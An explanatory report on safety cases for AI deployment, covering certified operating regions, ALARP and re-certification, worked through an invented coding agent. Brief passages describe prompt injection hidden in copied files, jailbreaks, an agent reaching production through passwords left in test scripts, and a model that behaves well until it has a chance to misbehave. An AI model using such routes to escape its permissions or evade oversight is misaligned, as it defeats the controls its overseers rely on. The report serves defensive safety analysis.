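# Safety cases for AI deployment: certified operating regions, monitoring and re-certification

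## What a safety case is and why permission to deploy AI might be provisional

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write them, and a regulator has to approve the case before licensing the operation. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and governments have been working out how to write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

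The most familiar definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56, which Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) quote in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The developer has to justify calling the system "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". "Acceptably" means that some risk remains. Because the argument covers only one application in one environment, a safety case for a chatbot that suggests recipes does not show that the same model is acceptably safe once it has a login on a bank's servers.

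A safety case is a developer's argument that an AI system's risk is low enough, including an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient to show it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use this focus on outcomes to distinguish a safety case from a collection of test results or a checklist of good practices. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

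### From reactors to frontier models

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. Habli and colleagues describe this as part of a move away from detailed rules. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, works out how to meet it and argues that it has done so. Offshore oil, railways and, most recently, high-rise housing followed, each after a fatal accident.

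*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) made an early and detailed proposal for advanced AI. A developer would have to show that the probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during a stated "deployment window" is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues argued for using safety cases in company policy and regulation. They reasoned that nobody yet knows which precise rules would make a frontier model safe and a handful of companies hold most of the expertise, so it makes sense to require those companies to explain why their models are safe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies.

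Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work, and that a careless operator can turn them into a paper exercise. That worry persists in the nuclear industry, where safety cases began. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) merged two older guides into one in 2026, and said in its announcement, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, that it wanted safety cases to return to being practical documents that operators use.

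Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases mostly come at the end of development, when the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues for release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing only confirms part of that. If AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out the through-life work, they can no longer cite the experience of other industries as support. This seems right, and it matters for time-limited permission because a developer whose whole argument is a clean set of pre-release tests has no other evidence of safety if those tests turn out to be unrepresentative.

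### Taking a safety case apart

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to offer a coding agent to 5,000 vetted business users for 90 days. The agent is an AI system that writes and edits software with little step-by-step direction. It may write to test branches, which are separate copies of a program for trying out changes, but not to production systems, the live software that customers depend on. A person must approve every merge of code from a test branch into the main program.

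Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They illustrate these with a general-purpose model open to almost anyone. The right-hand column applies the same parts to the invented agent.

| Part | Sketch by Buhl and colleagues | Coding agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model; an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff | 5,000 vetted users, 90 days, one version, test branches only |
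| Objectives: what "safe enough" means | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance over the 90 days of any unapproved change to a production system |
| Arguments: why the objectives hold | The model falls short of every capability the event would require | The agent's code can reach production only through a merge, and a person approves each one |
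| Evidence: the facts behind the arguments | Capability tests, outside attackers' reports, expert consultation | Audits of permissions, attempted break-outs, records of blocked merges |

The agent's objective allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unapproved change across 5,000 users over 90 days. That is 450,000 user-days, which works out to roughly one unapproved change per 450 million user-days. This calculation treats user-days as independent, which they aren't, because one bad update reaches every user at once. No company can test for that many user-days before release, so the developer has to argue from how the system is built, with tests in support.

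That argument consists of claims, statements that can be true or false. ONR's *Safety cases*, the regulator's current guide for its inspectors, gives a nuclear example, the claim that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and foreseeable faults. For the agent, the main claim might be that it cannot change a production system unless a person has approved the merge. Two lower claims support it. The agent's account has no permission to write to production, and the service that stores the code blocks any merge without a person's approval. A list of the account's permissions supports the first claim, as does a week in which hired attackers tried and failed to steer the agent into production. For the second, the company can produce the service's settings and its log of blocked merges.

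The case also rests on assumptions about the system or its surroundings. One is that the people approving merges read the code first. The company can require this in its terms of use, but it can't establish in advance that thousands of users will do it, so somebody has to keep checking after release.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from one to the other. The step could fail, for example, because of how some software teams test code. Their scripts automatically build and test new code on a test branch, and those scripts may contain passwords for live systems. The agent could then alter production through a script without merging anything. Both lower claims would be true but the main claim would be false, because the developer wrongly assumed that the lower claims covered every route. Other defeaters cast doubt on the evidence (the attackers tested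 last month's version of the agent) or on the claim itself (a log shows the agent writing to a live database).

The company could remove the passwords from the scripts, or offer the agent only to customers whose scripts hold none. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues treat this sort of revision as normal in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They worked through the case of a fictional robot maker that wants a frontier coding agent to write product code. They expect a newly found defeater to change the description of the system, or the decision itself, for instance by confining the agent to less critical work. But they list it as a warning sign when a case becomes coherent only because someone has narrowed the system boundary. Turning away customers with risky scripts reduces the risk, but if the company declares the scripts to be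 the customers' business and leaves them out of the analysis, the risk remains and reviewers no longer examine it.

### The argument, the decision and what the decision covers

Barrett and colleagues also distinguish the justification for safety from the system in its setting and from the decision to deploy. The same distinction is useful when permission is limited. The safety case is the argument, and the certificate is a reviewer's decision to accept it. The certified operating region (a descriptive phrase with no settled legal meaning) is the set of uses, users, settings, permissions and system versions for which the reviewer accepted the argument. A provisional certificate is permission that is limited in scope and time and lapses unless the developer meets its conditions.

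A deployment can leave its certified region, or its safety argument can fail, before its certificate expires. If an engineer at one customer gives the coding agent a production password on day 12, the agent is then outside its region, though the safety argument may be as good as before for every other customer. If a researcher finds the problem with the scripts on day 40, the safety argument has failed even though the certificate has 50 days left.

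Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator makes the final decision. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and decides.

### How safe is acceptably safe

Buhl and colleagues report that many industries sort risks into three bands. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable, and risks below a lower limit require no further action. The operator must reduce any risk between the two limits until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which British practitioners call ALARP.

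The rule goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five workers bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

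This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since a precaution can cost more than it saves and still be compulsory. HSE adds in its principles for inspectors that the disproportion may be larger when the risk is greater, that it has no formula for how large, and that a company's inability to pay is no excuse. If clearing passwords out of the scripts takes each of the agent's customers an hour, and leaving them in creates a real chance of a live service going down, the company would have a hard time justifying leaving them in.

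ALARP is hard to apply to AI. Inspectors usually judge it by comparing an operator with established good practice, and where a technology is too new to have any, HSE falls back on weighing risk against sacrifice directly. For the most extreme AI risks, that comparison is also difficult. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to carry infinite severity, and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem, but it's hard to see how. If the potential loss is infinite, no sacrifice to reduce the risk could ever be grossly disproportionate, so the developer would owe every precaution anyone could think of. A fixed limit, like the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues offer as an example, avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the number and defend it.

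The British rule is itself in dispute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, recalls that the country's highest court in 2011 called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and reports that a government taskforce now wants a test of plain proportionality. (Nail's law firm had proposed nearly the same test to the taskforce.) The taskforce's report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), also recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. The government told the UK Parliament in its reply, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026), that an independent expert panel would look at how the nuclear sector interprets tolerable risk. The meaning of "acceptable" is still unsettled after sixty years of safety cases, so AI regulators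 shouldn't expect to find an agreed definition they can adopt.

### Why the permission might be provisional

The evidence in a safety case comes from particular test conditions, and deployment may differ from them. Clymer and colleagues call this difference distribution shift. One of their examples is that users as a group may try harder than the evaluators did to find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Ten testers working on the coding agent for five days put in 50 person-days, while its users could put in 450,000. Most users just want working software, but it takes only a few looking for jailbreaks to find one.

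The system also changes after testing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the stable designs and known failure modes of aviation and nuclear engineering with AI systems, whose risks change when someone trains the model further, connects it to new software or puts it to a new use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that new prompts, new tools or a model update can alter agents, and that AI tools may even have selected or summarised the evidence in the safety case. Buhl and colleagues address some of these changes with a safety margin. Their sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, among other improvements, and requires a new safety case once the system exceeds that allowance. The margin doesn't cover changes in how people oversee the model. For example, a reviewer who reads every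 line in the first week may be approving merges with little scrutiny by the tenth.

Other failures come from inputs that are too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in deployment, which Clymer and colleagues call black swans. Suppose that one request in a million makes the coding agent do something destructive. A test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including one. If each of the 5,000 users sends 20 requests a day, the agent handles 9 million in 90 days, and the company should expect about nine destructive actions.

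Limits on users, permissions and time keep such surprises smaller and force someone to look at them. But an expiry date doesn't prevent harm on the first day, so the initial safety argument has to be good enough for the whole period it covers. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, that argument can't rely on learning from experience.

### The cycle of provisional certification

The developer proposes an operating region and writes a safety case for it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that the case list which changes or observations require restricting the system or checking it again. ONR likewise expects the scope of a nuclear safety case to include any time limits and assumptions on which its validity depends. If the reviewer accepts the case, the developer operates the system inside the region and monitors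 whether it stays there and whether the claims and assumptions still hold. For example, Buhl and colleagues say that a developer who has estimated how often a model refuses harmful requests should keep measuring the actual rate after release.

The reviewer looks at the case again when the period ends, or earlier if something goes wrong. Clymer and colleagues would require a reassessment before anyone extends the deployment window, and would have auditors revoke a certificate as soon as new evidence invalidates the case. For the coding agent, 90 days with good records and no incidents might justify renewing the certificate, or widening the region to 20,000 users. If a few customers had passwords in their scripts, the reviewer might narrow the region until those customers removed them. If the logs showed people approving long merges within seconds, the claim that a person checks the agent's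 work would be false for every customer, and the reviewer would have grounds to withdraw the certificate.

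## How a certified operating region is defined

Engineers who build driverless cars have long had to write down where and when a car may drive itself. They call the conditions the system is designed for its operational design domain (ODD). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes the standard definition, which covers surroundings such as weather, geography, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For a highway feature, the ODD might be divided motorways in daylight and dry weather, at up to 110 kilometres an hour.

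An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a system's designers intended it to handle. The certified operating region can be smaller, because it includes only the conditions a reviewer has accepted on evidence. If a company designed its car for rain but tested it only on dry roads, a careful reviewer would leave rain out of the certified region.

Separate limits on each condition are rarely enough. For example, a car may be safe at 110 kilometres an hour in clear weather and at lower speeds in thick fog, but unsafe at 110 kilometres an hour in thick fog. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an operational design domain (ODD) into a set of parameters, each with a range, and the relations between those parameters.

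Deciding how much detail to include is also hard. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot. If its designers list only "walls" and "doors" in the description, they miss that some sensors can't detect a translucent door. But recording every attribute of every object produces too many combinations to analyse. In the invented example of the coding agent, "test branch" is too general in the same way as "door", and the developer missed whether the scripts attached to the branch held passwords for live systems.

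Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the operational design domain (ODD) to general-purpose models. Khlaaf argued that nobody had defined an ODD for these models and that, given their many possible applications, this made their risks intractable to evaluate. The paper proposed assessing a general model separately for each intended use, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Its taxonomy has headings for the application, the people involved, possible routes of harm or attack, legally protected characteristics, and assets. These headings help people think of risks, but they don't yet define a boundary that anyone could check.

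### Listing permitted uses and contexts

One way to define the region is to list what the system may do and where. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr et al., 2022) defines it as a set of permitted (use, context) pairs, which designers and regulators revise as they learn. The coding agent might have permission for the pair (fix a failing test, a repository whose scripts contain no production passwords). The same fix in a repository whose scripts do contain them would be a different pair, which the reviewer could refuse.

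The designers begin with a model in four parts: the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations in the surroundings that it should withstand. Any part can change during testing. When the system fails in a context, the designers may drop that context, or they may keep it and add a module.

Testing has three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or on a mathematical model, sometimes before anyone has built the hardware, and shows whether the modules produce the intended behaviour. In transitional testing, the system operates in the real world under close control, for instance in an industrial park with little public traffic, and testers put it in hard situations to find out where it fails. Confirmatory testing is real use under heavy monitoring, restricted only by the permitted pairs. Designers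 learn how reliable the system is and whether users agree with its built-in notion of success, since a system can work as designed and still do something its users never wanted. A bad result at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the method with a drone that delivers a package while a delivery robot moves on the ground below. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it must land where it is and stay there until the connection returns. Landing on the robot's location counts as a crash. Their model is a grid in which the drone loses its connection with probability *p*₁ and regains it with probability *p*₂. They require that no crash happens before the package arrives, and a program computes the flight strategy most likely to meet that requirement.

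At first the designers know neither probability, so they assume the two are equal. On that assumption the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers rerun the model with the new information and might permit flights only where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet that limit, but a city might not, because concrete buildings weaken the signal. The designers could then fit a better radio, put up more signal towers or exclude the city.

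The designers could also have the drone land only on rooftops, where the robot can't go. The model then has a strategy that succeeds whatever the two probabilities are. The drone may have to wait on a roof for a long time, so the designers might need to add its battery to the model.

A 7% failure rate would be far too high for a real delivery service, and the grid leaves out nearly everything about flying, so the figures only illustrate the method. Two features of the method seem useful for AI more generally. The limit on *p*₁ replaces a vague word, "suburb", with something an engineer can measure. The rooftop rule removes the harmful outcome, so engineers don't need to measure *p*₁ to predict how often it would happen.

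*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with a limited operating region. A regulator might first permit a drone to fly in rural areas by day, then add towns or night flights if it performs well, and withdraw permissions if its performance worsens. How far evidence from rural flights applies to towns is a separate problem.

### Writing the limits as a formal envelope

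A list of use-context pairs grows quickly, since 30 uses and 40 contexts make 1,200 pairs. Several proposals from 2026 instead define an AI agent's operating region by rules.

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) define the region as an envelope with five components, ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩. Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subject areas, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, Γ the regulations that apply, and Λ the level of autonomy. In their example, an agent looks for money laundering at a financial firm. It may flag a suspicious transaction, file two kinds of official report or pass the matter to a person, but it may not approve a loan or execute a trade. One safety property forbids it to reveal to a customer that it has reported them. The agent stays inside its envelope if, at every step, its action is in Π, the subject is in Σ,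 and it satisfies every safety property in Φ and every regulation in Γ.

Tuan and Sanyal would issue a certificate that has an expiry date and covers one combination of code, model and rulebook, so a change to any of the three invalidates it. But their approval rule is looser than the envelope. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios is approved, and one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's sign-off. An agent that tipped off a suspect in one test out of 20 could therefore be approved, although the envelope forbids it from ever doing so.

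Their pilot study also shows how hard it is to test against such an envelope. They used language models to generate 1,800 scenarios in four ways and compared the results with a checklist of 125 legal requirements. Scenarios generated from a structured description of the industry's rules covered 48% of the requirements, compared with 33% for scenarios built around imagined user types and 41% when the model was told only the agent's role and industry. The difference between 48% and 41% was not statistically significant. The framework calls for 95% coverage, but a certificate based on these tests would leave about half of the requirements unexamined.

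In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu (a former US bank regulator), Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose giving each approved agent a profile. The profile records the claim that the agent works reliably within a boundary S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is its tier of autonomy, O its operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and C the controls around it. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average. The claim lapses at a set date, after a material change, or when the agent operates outside any part of the boundary.

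Each part of the boundary is a claim that specific evidence can disprove. The claim about autonomy fails if the approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex. The claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow an action outside A⁺, even one the agent has never taken. The claim about controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

In tier T2, an agent carries out multi-step tasks and a person approves every "material action". The coding agent writes to test branches without asking for approval, so it belongs in T2 only if those writes are not material. They are material for a customer whose scripts contain production passwords, and the agent is then running at a higher tier than its developer assumed, even though nobody has changed its settings.

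In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) also let permissions vary within the region. They treat the operational design domain (ODD) as a certified subset of all possible states of the world. Within it, an agent's autonomy level, its permitted actions and tools, and the maximum time it may work before a checkpoint depend on current conditions. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that part of the plan. A corridor is poorly lit, so the robot may use it only below a certain speed. These limits rely on the robot's estimate of its surroundings, so they won't keep it out of the closed room if it mistakes that room for an open one.

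Some rules are too vague to apply until someone breaks them into specific criteria. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, do this for a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. One criterion they derive from the rule "Do not increase transmission risk" is that the chatbot must ask about a person's vaccination status when it doesn't know it. An evaluator can read a single reply and judge whether it meets this criterion, answering yes, no or "cannot be determined".

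### How often each situation occurs

Lists and envelopes both specify which situations are inside the region, but not how common each one is. Measured accuracy depends on these frequencies, as Wiesbrock shows with a program that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy in use would be 90.7%. Neither tester made a mistake and every photograph was inside the region, but neither measured the accuracy a German customer would get.

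Wiesbrock proposes defining the region as a probability distribution. The developer divides the possible situations into classes, estimates how often each occurs, and draws test cases in those proportions. Ideally the developer keeps splitting classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice but argues that a rough estimate of the frequencies is better than none.

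Suppose the coding agent makes a serious error in one ordinary request out of 10,000 and in one database change out of 100. If database changes are 1% of requests, the overall error rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002,

or 2 in 10,000. If customers come to like the agent and database changes rise to 10% of requests, the rate becomes about 11 in 10,000. It has grown more than fivefold with the same model, the same users and the same permissions, and without a single request that the certificate excludes. A reviewer who accepted the lower figure should therefore put a limit on the mix of work.

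Frequency is a poor guide to severity. If testers draw cases strictly in proportion to frequency, they will hardly ever see a rare request that could do great damage. Hollek and colleagues have experts weight each criterion by the harm a failure would cause, so failing to ask about vaccination counts for more than failing to ask for a name. A developer needs the frequencies to estimate an overall failure rate, but also needs extra tests of the rare, severe cases.

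### Drawing the region from recorded data

Where experts can't say in advance what the limits should be, engineers may be able to get them from records of past operation. In the method of Christensen and colleagues, each recorded situation is a point in a space with one axis for each measured condition, such as speed or altitude. Around each point *xᵢ* they place a smooth bump, *αᵢ(x)*, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the bumps into one score:

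*α(x)* = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *αᵢ(x)*).

A situation that scores 0.5 on each of two bumps, and close to 0 on the rest, gets a combined score of 0.75. A situation counts as inside the region if its combined score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using recorded situations they had held back, so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of them, such as 10%. If they also have examples known to lie outside the region, they shrink the nearest bumps until those examples score close to zero.

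The method was tested on preliminary versions of an AI system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, for which the true region was already known. It used 622,110 recorded states for the part of the system that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and then scored a million test situations. The method erred mostly on the side of caution. More than 99% of the situations it placed inside the region belonged there, but at the 10% setting it recognised only 59% of the situations that belonged to the vertical region and 46% of those that belonged to the horizontal one, because the recorded states didn't cover large parts of either region.

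A simpler technique uses the convex hull, a surface stretched tightly around all the data points, and accepts everything inside it, including any hole in the middle of the data. In a test with such a hole, the convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points in the hole. The new method accepted 4%, and 0.6% after the researchers supplied examples from the hole.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limitation, that it finds where data are dense and not where operation is safe. If half of the coding agent's customers kept production passwords in their scripts, a region drawn from the agent's logs would include those customers. The method also performed poorly when data were sparse. In one test with five dimensions, the overlap between the derived region and the true one was below 3% with the default setting and as high as 59% with another. The method could still be useful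 for measurable parts of an agent's work, such as how many files it changes in a task or how long it runs, but there is no obvious way to represent a request in English as a handful of numbers.

### The coding agent's region in full

For a general-purpose model, the reviewer first needs to know which system the certificate covers. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment and owner, among other things. In their example, an agent with read-only access to a sealed test environment poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials. The region also needs limits on who uses the system and how much, since rare failures add up with use. It must name the safeguards that the safety case relies on and include an end date.

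The phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to define human supervision. Khlaaf's taxonomy lists nine roles such a person might have, from correcting the system to being a "warm body". The coding agent's safety case needs a person who corrects the system, so the definition of its operating region has to include that person's duties.

The table gives the whole region for the invented agent. Every figure in it is invented too.

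| Dimension | Inside the region | Outside the region | Action on exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | One named model with one fixed set of instructions | Any retrained model or changed instructions | The service refuses to run the new version |
| Software and tools | A listed code editor, test runner and code-storage service | Web browsing, email, other agents, tools that customers add | The service disconnects the tool and ends the task |
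| Permissions | Reading the customer's code, writing to test branches | Writing to the main program or to production, approving merges, editing logs | The company revokes the agent's credentials and checks live systems for changes |
| Uses | Writing, testing and explaining business software | Software that controls medical devices, vehicles or power plants; tools for attacking computers | The agent stops the task and staff review the account |
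| Customer's setup | Scripts that hold no production passwords | Any route from a test branch to a live system | The company suspends the agent for that customer until the route is closed |
| Users | 5,000 named employees of vetted businesses | Shared accounts, resale, public access | The company closes the account |
| Safeguards | Working misuse filter, activity log and stop switch | Failure of any one of them | The agent takes no new tasks from anyone until staff repair it |
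| Scale | 100,000 requests a day in total, two hours of unattended work per task | Anything above either limit | The service holds back further requests or pauses the task |
| Mix of work | Database changes up to 2% of requests in a week | A larger share | The service blocks further database changes and the company informs the reviewer |
| Human supervision | A person who knows the code reads and approves each merge | Automatic approval, approval of changes that nobody opened | The customer may not merge the agent's code until a reader is in place |
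| Duration | 90 days | Day 91 onwards | The agent takes no new tasks; customers can still read its branches |

Software can enforce the limits on version, tools, permissions, scale and duration. It can also require a person to click to approve each merge, but it can't ensure that the person has read the code.

The last column needs its own safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a separate claim that the system stays sufficiently safe outside its region, with evidence that it recognises the boundary and can cross it safely in both directions. For example, the drone responded to a lost connection by landing in place, which could itself put it on top of the robot. Stopping is nearly harmless for the coding agent, because no customer depends on a half-finished test branch. An agent running a hospital's bed allocation couldn't just stop, so its developer would have to arrange a handover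 to staff.

### Inputs that nobody can list

Hawkins and colleagues say that even an urban street has too many scenarios for anyone to specify them all in detail. Requests in natural language are even harder to specify fully. If a developer described each request to the coding agent by just 20 yes-or-no features, there would be about a million combinations, and a test of 10,000 requests would cover at most 1% of them.

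Limiting the subject helps less than it might appear to, because someone or something still has to decide whether each message is inside the region. The measles chatbot of Hollek and colleagues must decline questions about other diseases, but a parent who writes that a child has a fever and a rash doesn't know whether the cause is measles. In practice, another AI model will often make the decision, and it will have its own error rate.

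People, unlike the weather, can also choose inputs in order to cause a failure. For example, a phrase that makes the coding agent ignore its instructions might appear in only one in a billion requests from ordinary users. It would almost certainly not appear in 9 million such requests (the expected count is 0.009), but an attacker who knows the phrase can send it every time. A probability distribution built from ordinary use therefore doesn't predict what an attacker will do. Vetting the users doesn't solve the problem either, because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a file of free software that a vetted customer has copied into a project.

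Certifying an operating region doesn't work when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download a copy, retrain it, remove its safeguards and give it whatever permissions they like. The developer can't count the users, detect use outside the certified region or turn off the copies when the certification expires. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can find and take to court. A safety case for open release would have to cover every possible use and modification indefinitely, and nobody could reverse the release if the case turned out to be wrong.

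A business that runs an open-weight model can still have a certified region, because Hsu and colleagues attach their profile to a deployment and not to a model. For example, a bank could obtain a certificate if it ran an open model on its own servers with fixed tools and credentials. The certificate would cover the bank's agent but wouldn't make the release of the model any safer.

### Limiting what the agent can do

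This suggests defining the region mainly by actions and their consequences, and only secondarily by inputs. An administrator can list what the coding agent's account is able to do, but not everything people might write to the agent. If the account has no permission to write to production and there is no other route there, no prompt can give the agent access. This holds for mistakes, for attackers, and for a model that is itself trying to get out of the region. The drone's rooftop rule similarly removed the designers' need to know how often the connection would fail.

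*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents for running computer networks, concludes that an agent may recommend a change to a live system but should apply it only after checks that don't depend on the model. Of the 28 records the survey audited directly, 13 described operational systems, and none of those showed an agent with broad control of a network and no person in the loop.

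Hsu and colleagues apply the idea to platforms on which a bank's staff build their own agents. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are doing so. No reviewer could describe in advance what every agent will be used for, so the proposed platform certificate limits what any of them can do. Software, not just a written policy, must block forbidden actions, and no session may reach data outside its authorised context. A single counterexample disproves the claim that the platform enforces these limits and voids the profile of every agent that relies on the platform.

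Hsu and colleagues point out that a ceiling of this kind addresses only containment, not the quality of an agent's work. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank, in a trial alongside the bank's normal process. It missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent made this mistake without taking any forbidden action. The coding agent could likewise write a subtle security flaw that a tired reviewer then merges. In that case, limiting the agent's permissions has only shifted the risk to the reviewer.

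Permissions can also combine in ways that nobody intended, as the test branches and the customers' scripts did. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues want a separate profile for each deployed combination of capabilities. They note that even the teams who deploy agents don't always know how far their agents can reach. Gaps in that knowledge make an administrator's list of permissions less reliable.

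Limiting an AI system's permissions cannot prevent some harms. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon does harm just by answering, without access to anything else. A customer could likewise ask the coding agent for software that breaks into other companies' computers. The agent would write the program on a test branch, within its permissions, and the customer could copy it. The company's only defenses are its vetting of users and its misuse filter, both of which depend on judging people and language.

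## How tests and arguments support the region before deployment

Where limits on permissions can't prevent a harm, a developer has to argue that the model lacks the ability to cause it, that safeguards make misuse hard enough, or that the model reliably behaves well. The developer can also argue that barriers outside the model would prevent serious harm whatever the model tried to do (containment).

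### Three arguments about the model

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues described the usual evidence in 2024. A red team, people whose job is to attack or misuse a system, works out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out those plans. The developer has to show that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on worked examples. The assumption most likely to fail is that the red team thought of the best plans. Users may also build software around the model that makes it more capable than anything the team tried.

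In a safeguards argument, the developer concedes that the model can give dangerous help, but claims that refusals, filters and account bans make that help too slow or troublesome to get. The evidence is how long a red team takes to get it. The weak assumption is that it will take just as long after release, when far more people are looking for gaps and sharing what they find.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause harm but won't. The evidence is good behaviour across many varied tests, and the developer has to assume that the model behaves the same way outside them. But a model might behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances.

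They expected developers to rely on inability at first, then on safeguards and other controls, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on the judgement of AI advisers. Google DeepMind also plans to stop relying on inability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that once a model has dangerous capabilities, it needs explicit measures against their misuse.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic's models seem to have reached that point. In its September 2026 system card, a developer's account of how it tested a model, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Their successors are one model under two names, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow it to offer Fable to everyone.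 Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. In this report's terms, the same model has two operating regions, and the one open to everyone depends on a safeguards argument.

### From a cyber risk to a test result

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Some of them worked at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. A developer would fill in the template with results for its own model.

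The developer begins with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The fear is that the AI system makes this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. This inference can fail because a task that is hard for people may be easy for a model, so it makes sense to test some harder attacks as well.

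The developer then picks proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a short piece of text hidden in a computer system. Software can score these because the player either finds the text or doesn't. One set tests finding weaknesses (for example, identifying which file contains the flaw) and another tests exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the developer also needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search.

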